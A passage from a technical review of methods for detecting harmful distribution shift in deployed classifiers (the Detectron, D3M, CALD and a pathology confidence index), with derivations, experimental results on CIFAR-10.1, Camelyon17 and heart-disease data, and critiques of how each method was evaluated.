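A large network can learn to disagree with *f* on almost any inputs if it trains long enough. In one experiment, Ginsberg and colleagues trained networks to disagree with *f* on 100 images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.1, the later collection on which *f* is less accurate. The disagreement rate eventually approached 100 percent on both, at which point the test can't distinguish them. The gap between the two rates was widest after about 50 training steps, but ten steps were enough to separate shifted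 from unshifted batches almost perfectly.

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, training stops after ten passes through the data, or earlier if validation accuracy falls by more than 5 percent. The accuracy limit follows from how *g* learns. If the batch is an ordinary sample from P, *g* can disagree with *f* only by memorizing individual inputs, which tends to worsen its predictions on similar source inputs. If the batch is different, *g* may learn a pattern that distinguishes it and disagree with *f* there with little loss of accuracy on source inputs. As a general guide, the suggested training budget is one that leads the models to disagree with *f* on about half of an unshifted batch.

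They also write that the user may tune the training settings on either the new batch or source data, provided that the user then applies the same settings to both. Tuning on the new batch is risky because choosing the settings that produce the most disagreement on that batch, and only then running the calibration rounds, makes a false alarm more likely. Tuning on batches of source data avoids this problem.

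### Theorem 1 and its limits

The theoretical case for the test starts from a simpler procedure, in which *g* is already trained and the user draws n fresh inputs from each distribution. The user counts how often *g* contradicts *f* in each group. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if P = Q, the probability of a higher count in the deployment group is at most

p* = ½ · (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. If the probability is greater than p*, there must be covariate shift.

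When P = Q, the two counts have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the higher one. The probability that the deployment count is higher is therefore half the probability that the counts differ. A tie is least likely when *g* contradicts *f* on half of all inputs, and its probability is then C(2n, n)/4ⁿ. For n = 10 this is 0.176, so p* is about 0.41. For n = 50, p* is 0.46, and it approaches one half as n grows.

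The theorem is not a usable test by itself. A user sees only one pair of counts and cannot observe the probability that one exceeds the other, so they still need an ordinary significance test. The theorem also shows only that P and Q differ. Its proof holds for any fixed *g*, however the user trained it, and does not involve *f*'s errors.

Applying the theorem directly would also waste data, because it requires inputs that *g* has not seen. Suppose *g* disagrees with *f* on 10 percent of source inputs and 40 percent of new ones, and the user knows the source rate precisely. If five of ten new inputs are used to train *g*, only five remain for the test. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5 percent, the test must require at least three disagreements, so it detects only 32 percent of shifted batches. With ten unseen inputs, it would require at least four and detect 62 percent. Ginsberg adds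 that training a suitable *g* on so few inputs is very hard.

The Detectron therefore trains on the whole batch and measures disagreement on the same inputs. This inflates the disagreement rate equally for the new batch and the calibration rounds. If P = Q, the new batch is another random batch from the same source, so its rate should exceed the 95th percentile of the calibration rates about 5 percent of the time. This comparison controls false alarms without relying on Theorem 1.

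The paper also offers a Bayesian calculation for new inputs, which gives the probability that *g*'s true rate of disagreement with *f* is higher on Q than on P. Its prior treats every disagreement rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest that a user might act when the probability passes a threshold such as 80 percent. This would be a poor rule, because the prior alone can push the probability past the threshold. If *g* disagrees with *f* on 1,000 of 10,000 source inputs, the calculation gives a 90 percent probability of a higher rate on Q before the first new input arrives, since nine tenths of the possible rates lie above 10 percent. Four disagreements in 20 new inputs raise the probability to 95 percent, but an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.13.

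### Entropy instead of counts

A second version of the Detectron measures uncertainty. For each input, it averages the class probabilities from *f* and all k constrained disagreement classifiers and computes the entropy of the average:

H(x) = −Σ p̄_c ln p̄_c, with p̄_c = (f_c(x) + g¹_c(x) + … + gᵏ_c(x))/(k + 1).

If *f* gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a single *g* gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The entropy of these averages is 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. If *g* had given 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the entropy would be 0.42. The measure therefore responds to smaller shifts in the probabilities as well as to a change in the predicted class.

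A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the entropies in the new batch with those from the calibration rounds. Its p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way, because the models have trained on the inputs they are scoring. The user therefore computes a p-value for each calibration round against the other 99, and raises an alarm only if the new batch's p-value is below the 5th percentile of these.

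Entropy has an advantage in small batches. With ten inputs, the disagreement rate has only eleven possible values, so often no threshold gives a false-alarm rate close to 5 percent, and a stricter threshold reduces the test's power. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend entropy for the most powerful test and the disagreement rate for a result that is easier to interpret.

### The 2023 experiments

The first demonstration of the Detectron used three shifts. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 lowered *f*'s accuracy by ten points. Moving the heart-disease models from Cleveland and Hungary to Switzerland and Long Beach lowered the AUROC of the boosted trees by 0.18. The third shift was between hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue in which the model looks for metastatic cancer. A network trained on images from three hospitals was 93 percent accurate on images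 from those hospitals and 81 percent accurate on images from another hospital.

For each shift, Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 random batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs and set every test's false-alarm rate on unshifted data to 5 percent. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches detected. The last column shows the best of seven rival tests in each row.

| Shift | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best rival |
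|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37 | 35 | 33 (ensemble, entropy) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54 | 56 | 52 (ensemble, entropy) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 (ensemble, disagreement) |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97 | 97 | 42 (deep kernel MMD) |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 62 (deep kernel MMD) |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 89 (Mahalanobis) |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24 | 45 | 15 (classifier test, H-divergence) |
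| Heart disease | 20 | 57 | 88 | 51 (classifier test) |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82 | 100 | 98 (classifier test) |

The ensembles are the most informative rivals to compare with the Detectron, because they show what training for contradiction adds. An ensemble is a set of ordinary models that differ only in their random starting points, and the test measures how much they disagree or how uncertain they are together. With 10 or 20 images from CIFAR-10.1, training for contradiction added little or nothing, since the differences were smaller than the standard error of about 5 points. With 50 images, the gain was clear. On Camelyon17, the Detectron detected 97 percent of batches of ten, against 14 percent for the better ensemble test.

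None of the competing methods did well throughout. Deep kernel MMD was the best of them on small Camelyon17 batches, but it detected only 5 percent of the CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50, which is no better than chance. On this evidence, a user who does not know what kind of shift to expect has good reason to prefer the Detectron.

The paper also evaluates Projection Norm, which predicts a model's error on unlabelled data, as a shift test. Projection Norm detected shift in 39 percent of CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50 images and needed batches of about 500 to detect it in nearly all cases.

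The heart-disease results need more caution. The Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used boosted trees, while the other tests used a small neural network, so part of the difference may come from the model. The classifier test caught up with the Detectron at about 40 patients. Only 119 source patients were held out, and if the calibration rounds drew on these, any two batches of 50 would share about 21 patients on average. The rounds would then vary less than independent batches, and the real false-alarm rate could be above 5 percent.

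### Detecting change and detecting harm

The experiments did not measure how often the Detectron raises an alarm on a benign shift, because all three shifts tested lowered the model's performance. A test that raised an alarm at every change in the inputs, harmful or not, would have scored just as well. The null hypothesis was that the input distribution had not changed (P = Q), and the calibration rounds used only unshifted data, so the 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to unshifted inputs.

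Suitable benign shifts were available. Ginsberg and colleagues had shown that a network keeps its accuracy on digits rotated to new angles, and Ginsberg notes that a simple network classifies MNIST digits almost perfectly whether or not the corners of the images are blacked out. Running the Detectron on either shift would have tested directly whether it avoids false alarms when a change is harmless. The thesis reports detection rates only for the same three harmful shifts as the paper.

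The test may sometimes raise a false alarm. Ginsberg concedes that with a sufficiently flexible model, training for disagreement is equivalent to training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A network that can recognize new inputs can contradict *f* on exactly those and leave its other predictions alone. To prevent this, the Detectron starts from *f*'s weights, keeps *f*'s training method and stops early. How well these restraints work has to be tested by experiment and will vary with the network and the length of training.

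On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, *f* was more accurate on the images that no model had contradicted, and its accuracy on those images rose as the number of models grew. The models therefore tended to contradict *f* first where it was wrong. The contradicted inputs are a sensible place to look for mistakes, but this result does not show that a higher disagreement rate means a higher error rate.

The difference matters when an alarm leads a user to withhold a model. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that such alarms could lead hospitals to deny a useful model to some populations, who would then get worse care. They give no error rates for this example, so it is unclear whether the model was less accurate for people with darker skin.

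### Whether the hospital data show covariate shift

The 2023 experiments used labels to confirm that performance had dropped on all three datasets. They did not check the covariate-shift assumption that a change in the inputs alone caused the drop.

For Camelyon17, it is plausible that the probability of cancer given the pixels is the same at the new hospital as at the original three, as covariate shift assumes. The new hospital's images have visibly higher contrast because it used different equipment, and a scanner does not alter the tissue. The assumption would still fail if a shade that usually indicates healthy tissue at one hospital usually indicated a tumour at another. If no image from the new hospital could have come from the original three, no data could contradict the assumption, because there would be no shared inputs on which to compare labels.

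The assumption is harder to defend for the heart-disease data. To limit missing values, Ginsberg and colleagues used nine of the 14 features that researchers usually take from this collection, and they filled the remaining gaps with a program's estimates. A measured cholesterol level gives information about a patient that an estimated one does not, so if the share of estimated values differs between hospitals, patients with identical records have different probabilities of disease. The same happens if the five omitted features affect the diagnosis and are distributed differently at the two sets of hospitals.

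The size of the fall also suggests that covariate shift may not be the only cause. The features individually have similar distributions at the two sets of hospitals, yet the neural network's AUROC fell so far that the network tended to rank healthy patients above sick ones. Covariate shift can do this if the features occur in new combinations and the network extrapolates badly. A change in how the features relate to the disease would be a simpler explanation, and the data probably contain both kinds of shift.

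None of this affects how often the Detectron flags a shift, because it never uses the new labels, but it does affect what the detection rates mean. If concept shift caused most of the drop in performance, the test detected a change in the inputs that happened to accompany the drop. If the relation between features and disease had changed while the inputs stayed the same, the test would have flagged about 5 percent of batches, however badly the model performed.

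### A flaw with more than two classes

In December 2025, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* identified a fault in the disagreement cross-entropy. The Detectron is meant to maximize a count of contradictions, but gradient descent needs a smooth loss, so the disagreement cross-entropy replaces the count. A replacement loss is Bayes consistent if a completely flexible model that reaches the lowest possible loss, given unlimited data, also reaches the best possible count. The paper proves that the Detectron's loss fails this condition whenever there are more than two classes. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss for training critics also fails it.

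A case with three classes shows the problem. Suppose *f* predicts class 1, and compare two possible outputs of *g*. The first is (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), which clearly contradicts *f*. The second is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), which narrowly agrees with it. The old loss averages the negative logarithms of the last two probabilities, and the new loss proposed in the paper is

ℓ_new = −ln(1 − probability of *f*'s class).

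| Output of *g* | Prediction | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | class 2, contradicts *f* | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | class 1, agrees with *f* | 1.11 | 0.42 |

Lower is better, so the old loss ranks the agreeing output above the disagreeing one. This happens because of the 0.05 for class 3. The old loss penalizes a low probability for any class other than *f*'s, although a model needs to favor only one other class to disagree with *f*. The new loss depends only on how much probability *f*'s class receives.

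Ginsberg and colleagues had proved a weaker property, that the best contradicting output has a lower loss than any agreeing one. With three classes, its loss is ln 2 (0.69), while an agreeing output's loss is at least ln 3 (1.10). The guarantee covers only the best output, but a model that also has to fit the source data usually produces a compromise. Among such compromises, the old loss can be lower for an output that agrees than for one that contradicts.

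Let r be an input's source frequency divided by its weighted deployment frequency, which is its deployment frequency multiplied by the weight on disagreement. Contradicting *f* is worthwhile whenever r is below 1, because the gain on deployment inputs then exceeds the loss on source inputs. With N classes, the old loss leads to a contradiction of *f* only when r is below 1/(N − 1). For ten classes, the weighted deployment frequency would have to be more than nine times the source frequency.

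The paper claims that the new loss is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but its proof wrongly assumes that *g* agrees with *f* only if *f*'s class receives more than half of the probability. With three or more classes, a class can win with less. Suppose there are three classes and r = 0.6, where *g* should contradict *f*. Under either loss, the best probability for *f*'s class is 0.375. The old loss requires an even split of the rest, which gives (0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125), so *g* agrees with *f*. The new loss allows any split, so both this output and (0.375, 0.60, 0.025) minimize it, but only the second contradicts *f*. A model can therefore minimize the new loss and still wrongly agree with *f*.

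The new loss is still an improvement because it at least allows the right choice. In this example, *g* disagrees with *f* whenever one of the other classes receives more than three fifths of the remaining probability, and a trained network rarely divides it evenly.

The theory applies to unlimited data, but the Detectron trains briefly on a few dozen inputs, so experiments have to show the practical benefit. The two losses are identical for two classes, so the 2023 results on Camelyon17 and heart disease are unaffected. To compare the losses, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* used the heart-disease data with its original five levels of severity instead of just healthy and ill. Over 500 repetitions, the AUROC for telling shifted from unshifted batches rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50.

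These gains are well beyond sampling error, but they come from one dataset and one harmful shift. Because the new loss makes the test more sensitive, the test may also flag benign shifts more often. The new loss's effect on the entropy version is also uncertain. The old loss raises entropy on the new batch by pushing *g* to spread its probability evenly over the other classes. The new loss does not push *g* this way, so a user who adopts it should check whether entropy still gives the more powerful test.

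### Cost and scope

The calibration rounds account for most of the computing. A hundred rounds of up to five models each require as many as 500 training runs, and every new batch needs up to five more. Black-box shift detection, by comparison, only runs *f* on the inputs. Calibration needs only source data, so the user can complete it before deployment, but must repeat it for each batch size.

Training is quick on tabular data. Each boosted-tree model in the heart-disease experiment took less than five seconds to train, so 500 would take less than 42 minutes. Large networks take longer, though each copy starts from *f*'s weights and needs little further training. On Camelyon17, Ginsberg and colleagues saved time by using a random 50,000 of the 302,436 training images in each pass. They consider the extra computation justified in high-risk settings such as healthcare.

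Access may be a greater obstacle than computing time. The test requires *f* itself, its training procedure and the labelled source data. A hospital that bought its model may have none of these, and privacy rules may prevent the supplier from sharing patient records. The supplier could run the calibration rounds, but someone with access to the source data would still have to train new models against every batch.

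The Detectron also works only for classifiers. If a model predicts a number, such as length of stay in days, almost any other model's prediction will differ slightly for every patient, so counting contradictions would be useless. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest training models to differ from *f* as much as possible on the batch, by a measure such as squared error, while still predicting well on source data, but they did not test this.

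## Avoiding false alarms on harmless shifts

A good test for harmful shift raises no alarm when the inputs change but the model still works. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) shows why this is hard. Images from both hospitals it compared differed greatly from the reference images, but the model performed substantially worse on only one hospital's images.

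The model, PathGen-CLIP, compares images with text. Its developers trained it on 1.6 million pathology images paired with descriptions. Guan and Zhou gave it one short description of a tumour and one of normal tissue, and it converted an image's similarity to each into a probability. They tested it without further training on Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from the Detectron experiments. Their reference set was 33,560 images from hospitals 1 to 3, which used the same type of scanner. Hospitals 4 and 5 each used a different type.

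They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them with tumours, from each of these two hospitals. They measured how far each batch was from the reference set and divided that distance by the average for batches drawn from the reference set. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was about 25 times that average at both hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times the average at hospital 4 and 270 times at hospital 5. Yet the model's AUROC fell by 0.23 to 0.25 at hospital 4 and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at hospital 5, even though hospital 5 was farther from the reference set by Mahalanobis distance.

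A different model can still perform worse on the images from hospital 5. Nguyen and colleagues use that hospital as an example of a harmful shift for networks trained on hospitals 1 to 3. The change of scanner may have affected PathGen-CLIP less because it had never trained on Camelyon17.

As a more direct sign of harm, Guan and Zhou propose an index of the model's confidence,

index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|,

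where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. The index is 0 if every prediction is a coin toss and 1 if every prediction is certain. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at hospital 4, where many predictions moved towards 0.5, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at hospital 5. A second version based on entropy moved in the same directions.

The index moved in the right direction in all 40 batches, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The 20 batches from hospital 4 contain 100,000 images drawn from a pool of 34,904, so they overlap heavily, and the study effectively compares two hospitals. An index unrelated to harm would get both directions right by chance one time in four. The index also changed about twice as much at the hospital where the AUROC barely moved as it did at the other. Every batch was half tumours, a balance that a hospital can't create without labels. If the model's predictions are less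 confident for tumours than for normal tissue, a rise in the share of tumours would lower the index even if the model worked as well as before.

### Sampled disagreement

D3M, the monitoring algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, also relies on the model's outputs. It needs a network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each class's score a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The base model predicts the class with the highest average probability over many random draws of the scores.

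The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network and its Bayesian last layer on the source data.
2. Take a batch of held-out source inputs. For each input, draw a set of scores, convert them to probabilities, and draw a label at random with those probabilities. Record the share of the batch on which these labels differ from the base model's predictions. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share, the maximum disagreement rate.
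3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 source batches and store the 1,000 maxima.
4. In deployment, apply step 2 to each new batch. Raise an alarm if its maximum is in the top 5 or 10 percent of the stored record, depending on the chosen level.

To run D3M, a hospital needs only the network and a list of 1,000 numbers. It doesn't need the training data or have to retrain anything, so D3M avoids the Detectron's main practical obstacles. But the developer has to build the network with a Bayesian last layer from the start, and a hospital can't add one to a boosted-tree model it has already bought.

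D3M's theory concerns good models that disagree with *f* as much as possible, but the algorithm draws each patient's label independently, so the labels for a batch do not come from one coherent alternative model. The algorithm divides the scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, and this temperature was 1 in every experiment except Camelyon17. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a sampled label differs from the base model's prediction is exactly one minus the model's confidence in that prediction.

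Suppose the model is 90 percent confident about each of 50 patients. A typical set of labels then disagrees on five of them, and the most disagreements in any of 5,000 sets is usually about 14. If confidence falls to 80 percent, that maximum is usually about 21. D3M is therefore largely a test of average confidence. With two classes, Guan and Zhou's index is also a measure of average confidence (twice the average, minus one). Both will miss a shift where the model makes confident mistakes.

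### How well D3M detects harm

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the three harmful shifts from the Detectron experiments. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches detected, as a mean and standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 28 | 69 ± 33 | 93 ± 10 | 99 ± 1 |
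| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 ± 10 | 45 ± 10 | 74 ± 12 | 91 ± 11 | 99 ± 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 89 ± 20 | 93 ± 5 | 99 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

The variation between runs matters because a hospital will probably train its monitor only once. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation was 33 points, so some runs detected nearly every batch and others perhaps a third of them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods and sensitive to its settings.

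The D3M paper describes the method's power as comparable to that of the best rivals, but the comparison favours D3M, which was apparently allowed twice the false-alarm rate. The paper sets the rate on unshifted data at 10 percent for all experiments, yet its figures for the rival methods are identical, down to the error margins, to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023 for a 5 percent rate. If a test's statistic follows a normal distribution, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent increases a power of 82 percent to about 90 percent.

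Nguyen and colleagues' table also leaves out the entropy version of the Detectron, which detected the shift in 88 percent of batches of 20 heart patients, while D3M detected it in 25 percent. On this evidence, D3M is weaker than the Detectron on small batches of tabular data, and its advantages are speed and privacy.

Two further choices affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10 percent on fresh source data, and kept only those. This filter is reasonable because a hospital could apply it before deployment. But they also chose the settings for each batch size partly by how often D3M detected the shift, which a hospital can't measure for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

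### Quiet years and an age shift

To test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, Nguyen and colleagues used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained a model on admissions up to mid-2017 to predict death within 14 days, validated it on the rest of that year, and then monitored it over the eight half-years from 2018 to 2021 in batches of 200 patients.

The model's performance hardly changed over those four years, although the share of patients who died varied between 3.0 and 4.5 percent and the period included the start of the pandemic. D3M, set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, seldom raised an alarm. The other tests did so more often, which suggests that the inputs had changed noticeably.

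In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. The model's performance fell clearly as their share grew, and D3M and all the competing methods detected the change. About 0.8 percent of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8 percent of the oldest group, so even a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been wrong nearly ten times as often in the oldest group.

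These results are encouraging, but the two shifts differ in size as well as in harm. Replacing young adults with people over 85 changes the inputs far more than the passage of a few years does, so a test that responded only to the size of a shift could have produced the same results. To tell whether the test responds to harm or only to size, researchers would need to try it on harmless shifts as large as the harmful ones.

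### CALD and tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN*, which shares two authors with the D3M paper, comes closer to such a comparison. It proposes a test called CALD for tabular foundation models, which make predictions for spreadsheet-like data. Developers train these models once, on millions of synthetic datasets. A user supplies labelled examples along with new cases, and the model predicts the new cases' labels in a single pass without further training. The paper uses two such models, TabPFN and TabICL.

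Retraining a model of this kind for each batch, as the Detectron would, is impractical. CALD instead adjusts only the decoder, the small final part that turns internal features into class probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Set aside 128 labelled source examples as an anchor set. Keep these, and the 1,024 labelled examples supplied to the model, the same throughout.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled inputs and record the model's predictions for them.
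3. Train the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting its original predictions on the batch. The penalty for agreement is the Detectron's disagreement cross-entropy.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
5. Do this for 50 source batches, then for the new batch. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the source losses.

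The Detectron counts contradictions on the new batch, while CALD measures how much producing them interferes with predictions on labelled source data, the anchor set. If the batch resembles the anchor set, reversing predictions on the batch also tends to spoil those on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new inputs have very different internal features, the decoder can reverse its predictions on them and still learn the anchor labels, so a low anchor loss is a sign of shift.

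Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss. One training step of size η changes the anchor loss by about

−η · (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e).

Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 1. If the two aims conflict and g_a · g_e is −0.8, the anchor loss falls by 0.2η. It falls five times as much, by η, if the gradients are unrelated and their dot product is zero.

The paper proves that when the new batch comes from the source distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most

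α + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen level and K is the number of calibration rounds. With 50 rounds and a level of 5 percent, the limit is about 7 percent. The argument is that, if nothing has changed, the new batch's loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 losses. It gives no protection against alarms on benign shifts, where the new batch does come from a different distribution.

Under the paper's main theorem, the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches if their features are nearly unrelated to those of the anchor examples. This condition held on none of the ten datasets tested, so the theorem does not cover them. The proposed mechanism probably does operate, since direct measurements showed weaker conflict between gradients on shifted data in nine of the ten cases. However, the theorem concerns only whether the inputs have shifted, not whether the shift has harmed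 the model.

### Fourteen shifts

The paper compares CALD with 15 other tests on 14 shifts, seven labeled benign in the paper and seven harmful. Half the datasets are ordinary tables, and the rest are images or texts that other networks converted into numbers. For each dataset, the researchers ran ten repetitions with 50 shifted batches in each. The table shows the percentage of batches that set off an alarm for CALD and for two of the other tests, the model's own confidence and MMD.

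| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes | +2.3 | 92 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 8 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100 | 24 | 45 | 100 |
| Folktables (income) | −3.1 | 2 | 58 | 47 | 100 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 73 | 3 | 37 | 46 |
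| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 68 |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 | 100 |
| PACS (art styles) | −27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Adult Income, where the shift is from men to women and accuracy rose, 12 of the 15 other methods raised a false alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none. Averaged over the seven benign shifts, CALD with TabICL raised false alarms on 43 percent of batches, compared with 55 percent for confidence and 83 percent for MMD. All three detected 94 or 95 percent of the harmful shifts. GradOrth, which checks how well an input's features fit the main directions of variation in the source data, had a lower false alarm rate (36 percent) but missed about a quarter of the harmful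 batches.

Suppose one shift in five is harmful, and the tests perform as they did here on average. An alarm from MMD then raises the probability of harm only from 20 to 22 percent. An alarm from CALD with TabICL raises it to 36 percent, the best result in the comparison, but most of these alarms would still be false.

CALD with TabPFN did worse than plain confidence, detecting 77 percent of harmful batches with a false-alarm rate of 53 percent. The paper suggests that TabPFN's smaller decoder can't represent subtle differences between groups of inputs. On Waterbirds, CALD with TabPFN detected 46 percent of shifted batches, with a standard deviation of 46 points across repetitions, so it detected almost all of them in some repetitions and almost none in others.

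The 15 competing methods do not include the Detectron or D3M, because neither suits a model that users never train. As a result, there is no direct comparison of the three disagreement tests on benign shifts.

### Why CALD fired on Diabetes and Bank

CALD raised an alarm on at least 92 percent of the Diabetes batches and at least 98 percent of the Bank batches. In the Diabetes data, the shift is from emergency to planned admissions. The Bank data come from telephone sales calls, and the shift is from the summer of 2008 to the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

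The Diabetes result shows that CALD's statistic does not measure harm. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss was 0.35 lower on shifted batches than on source batches, while the gap was 0.07 on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by almost nine points. TabPFN's predictions for the planned admissions were on average slightly more certain than before. But these patients' features differed a little from those of emergency patients. This slightly reduced the conflict between the two gradients, and the effect built up over 50 training steps.

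Accuracy depends only on how much of the data falls in the mistake region, while the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere in the inputs. The paper concludes that no test based on features can respond only to harmful shifts. In an artificial example with two features, the inputs were moved along the boundary between the classes, which does no harm. CALD's detection stayed near chance when the inputs moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised an alarm when they moved by 2.1. CALD therefore tolerates harmless shifts only when they are fairly small.

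### Learning rates chosen with shifted data

CALD's good results on benign shifts also depend on how the researchers set the learning rate, the size of each training step. For each dataset and model, they tried three rates and looked for the largest rate at which the difference between source and shifted batches had settled by the later training steps. This search requires batches already known to be shifted, which a user doesn't have before deployment. The researchers acknowledge that CALD's false-alarm guarantee does not cover this procedure.

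None of the rates passed for Adult Income with either model, Folktables with TabPFN, or CelebA with TabICL, so the researchers used the smallest. These four cases also had the lowest alarm rates in the table. In all four, the anchor loss was usually higher on shifted batches, the opposite of what the theory predicts. CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is unusually low, so it did not raise one here. On Adult Income, the loss separated source from shifted batches perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but in the direction that does not trigger an alarm.

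All four reversals occurred on benign shifts, so a rise in the anchor loss might indicate that a shift is harmless, but four cases, all at a fallback learning rate, are too few to establish this. The Adult Income result also accounts for CALD's entire lead over plain confidence. On the other six benign shifts, CALD with TabICL raised alarms on 50 percent of batches and plain confidence on 48 percent.

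Even on Adult Income, the comparison may be unfair to the confidence test. The paper adjusted the direction of the rival methods' scores so that their AUROC was never below 0.5. If the model was more confident about women, as its higher accuracy on them suggests, the confidence test may have fired because confidence rose. In that case, a version that fired only when confidence fell would have raised no alarm, just as CALD raised none.

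According to the paper, a single learning rate fixed in advance gives similar detection on average, with false-alarm rates on unshifted data close to the theoretical limit. This version is the better choice for users because it is the only one that they could actually run and that the guarantee covers.

### Whether the benign shifts were benign

How many of these alarms were false depends on where the paper draws the line between benign and harmful shifts. It sets the cutoff at a 4.8-point drop in accuracy, based on a loose bound on sampling error rather than on how much harm the mistakes do. On Bank, accuracy fell 4.3 points, from 90.2 to 85.9 percent, which is below the cutoff. But with 1,280 examples from each period, that drop is more than three standard errors, so the model probably did get worse.

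For a user with a tolerance of three points, Folktables, Bank and CelebA are harmful shifts. The alarms on Bank then count as correct detections, but CALD's lack of alarms on CelebA with TabICL, and on Folktables with TabPFN, counts as a failure. With these labels, CALD with TabICL fires on 34 percent of benign batches and 83 percent of harmful ones, compared with 51 and 85 percent for confidence. A tolerance of ten points would instead make CivilComments and Camelyon17 benign, and CALD with TabICL fired on nearly every batch of both. CALD has no tolerance setting, so users cannot adjust the test to match their own tolerance.

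Whether a shift counts as benign also depends on whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. On CelebA, the error rate nearly doubled, from 4.8 to 9.2 percent, but the paper calls the shift benign and counts raising no alarm as correct. Accuracy improved only on Adult Income and Diabetes, so only these two shifts are benign under every tolerance, absolute or relative. CALD never raised an alarm on Adult Income but almost always did on Diabetes.

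### Adding a second signal

The paper suggests a second signal to filter out false alarms. It is the average probability the model gives to the true labels of the anchor set, minus its average confidence on the new batch. If the first is 0.90 and the second is 0.82, the estimated loss of accuracy is eight percentage points. The combined test fires only if CALD fires and this estimate exceeds a limit, which the user could set to the largest loss they would tolerate.

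The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't make false alarms more frequent on any shift. It would probably have cancelled many of the false alarms on Diabetes, where the model's predictions became slightly more certain. But it would also cancel correct alarms whenever the model's predictions are confident but wrong. The estimate is accurate only if confidence still matches accuracy on the new inputs, and checking that requires labels from deployment.

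Before relying on a test, a hospital can measure how often it fires on harmless shifts by running it on past periods or wards where the inputs changed and the outcomes are now known. The hospital should label each shift harmful or harmless according to its own tolerance for lost performance. The half-year experiment by Nguyen and colleagues used essentially this design. The design's weakness is that it provides few distinct shifts, since many batches from the same half-year count as little more than one case. If a test doesn't fire on any of eight independent harmless shifts, its true false-alarm rate on such shifts could still be as high as 31 percent.

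## Tracking error over time with few or late labels

Once true labels arrive, even for only some patients, a hospital can measure its model's error rate instead of inferring it from the inputs. It will want to check that rate repeatedly, which requires a different kind of test than checking once.

### Why repeating a one-off test misleads

A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm on 5 percent of unshifted batches. If a hospital runs it every week on new, unshifted patients, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent.

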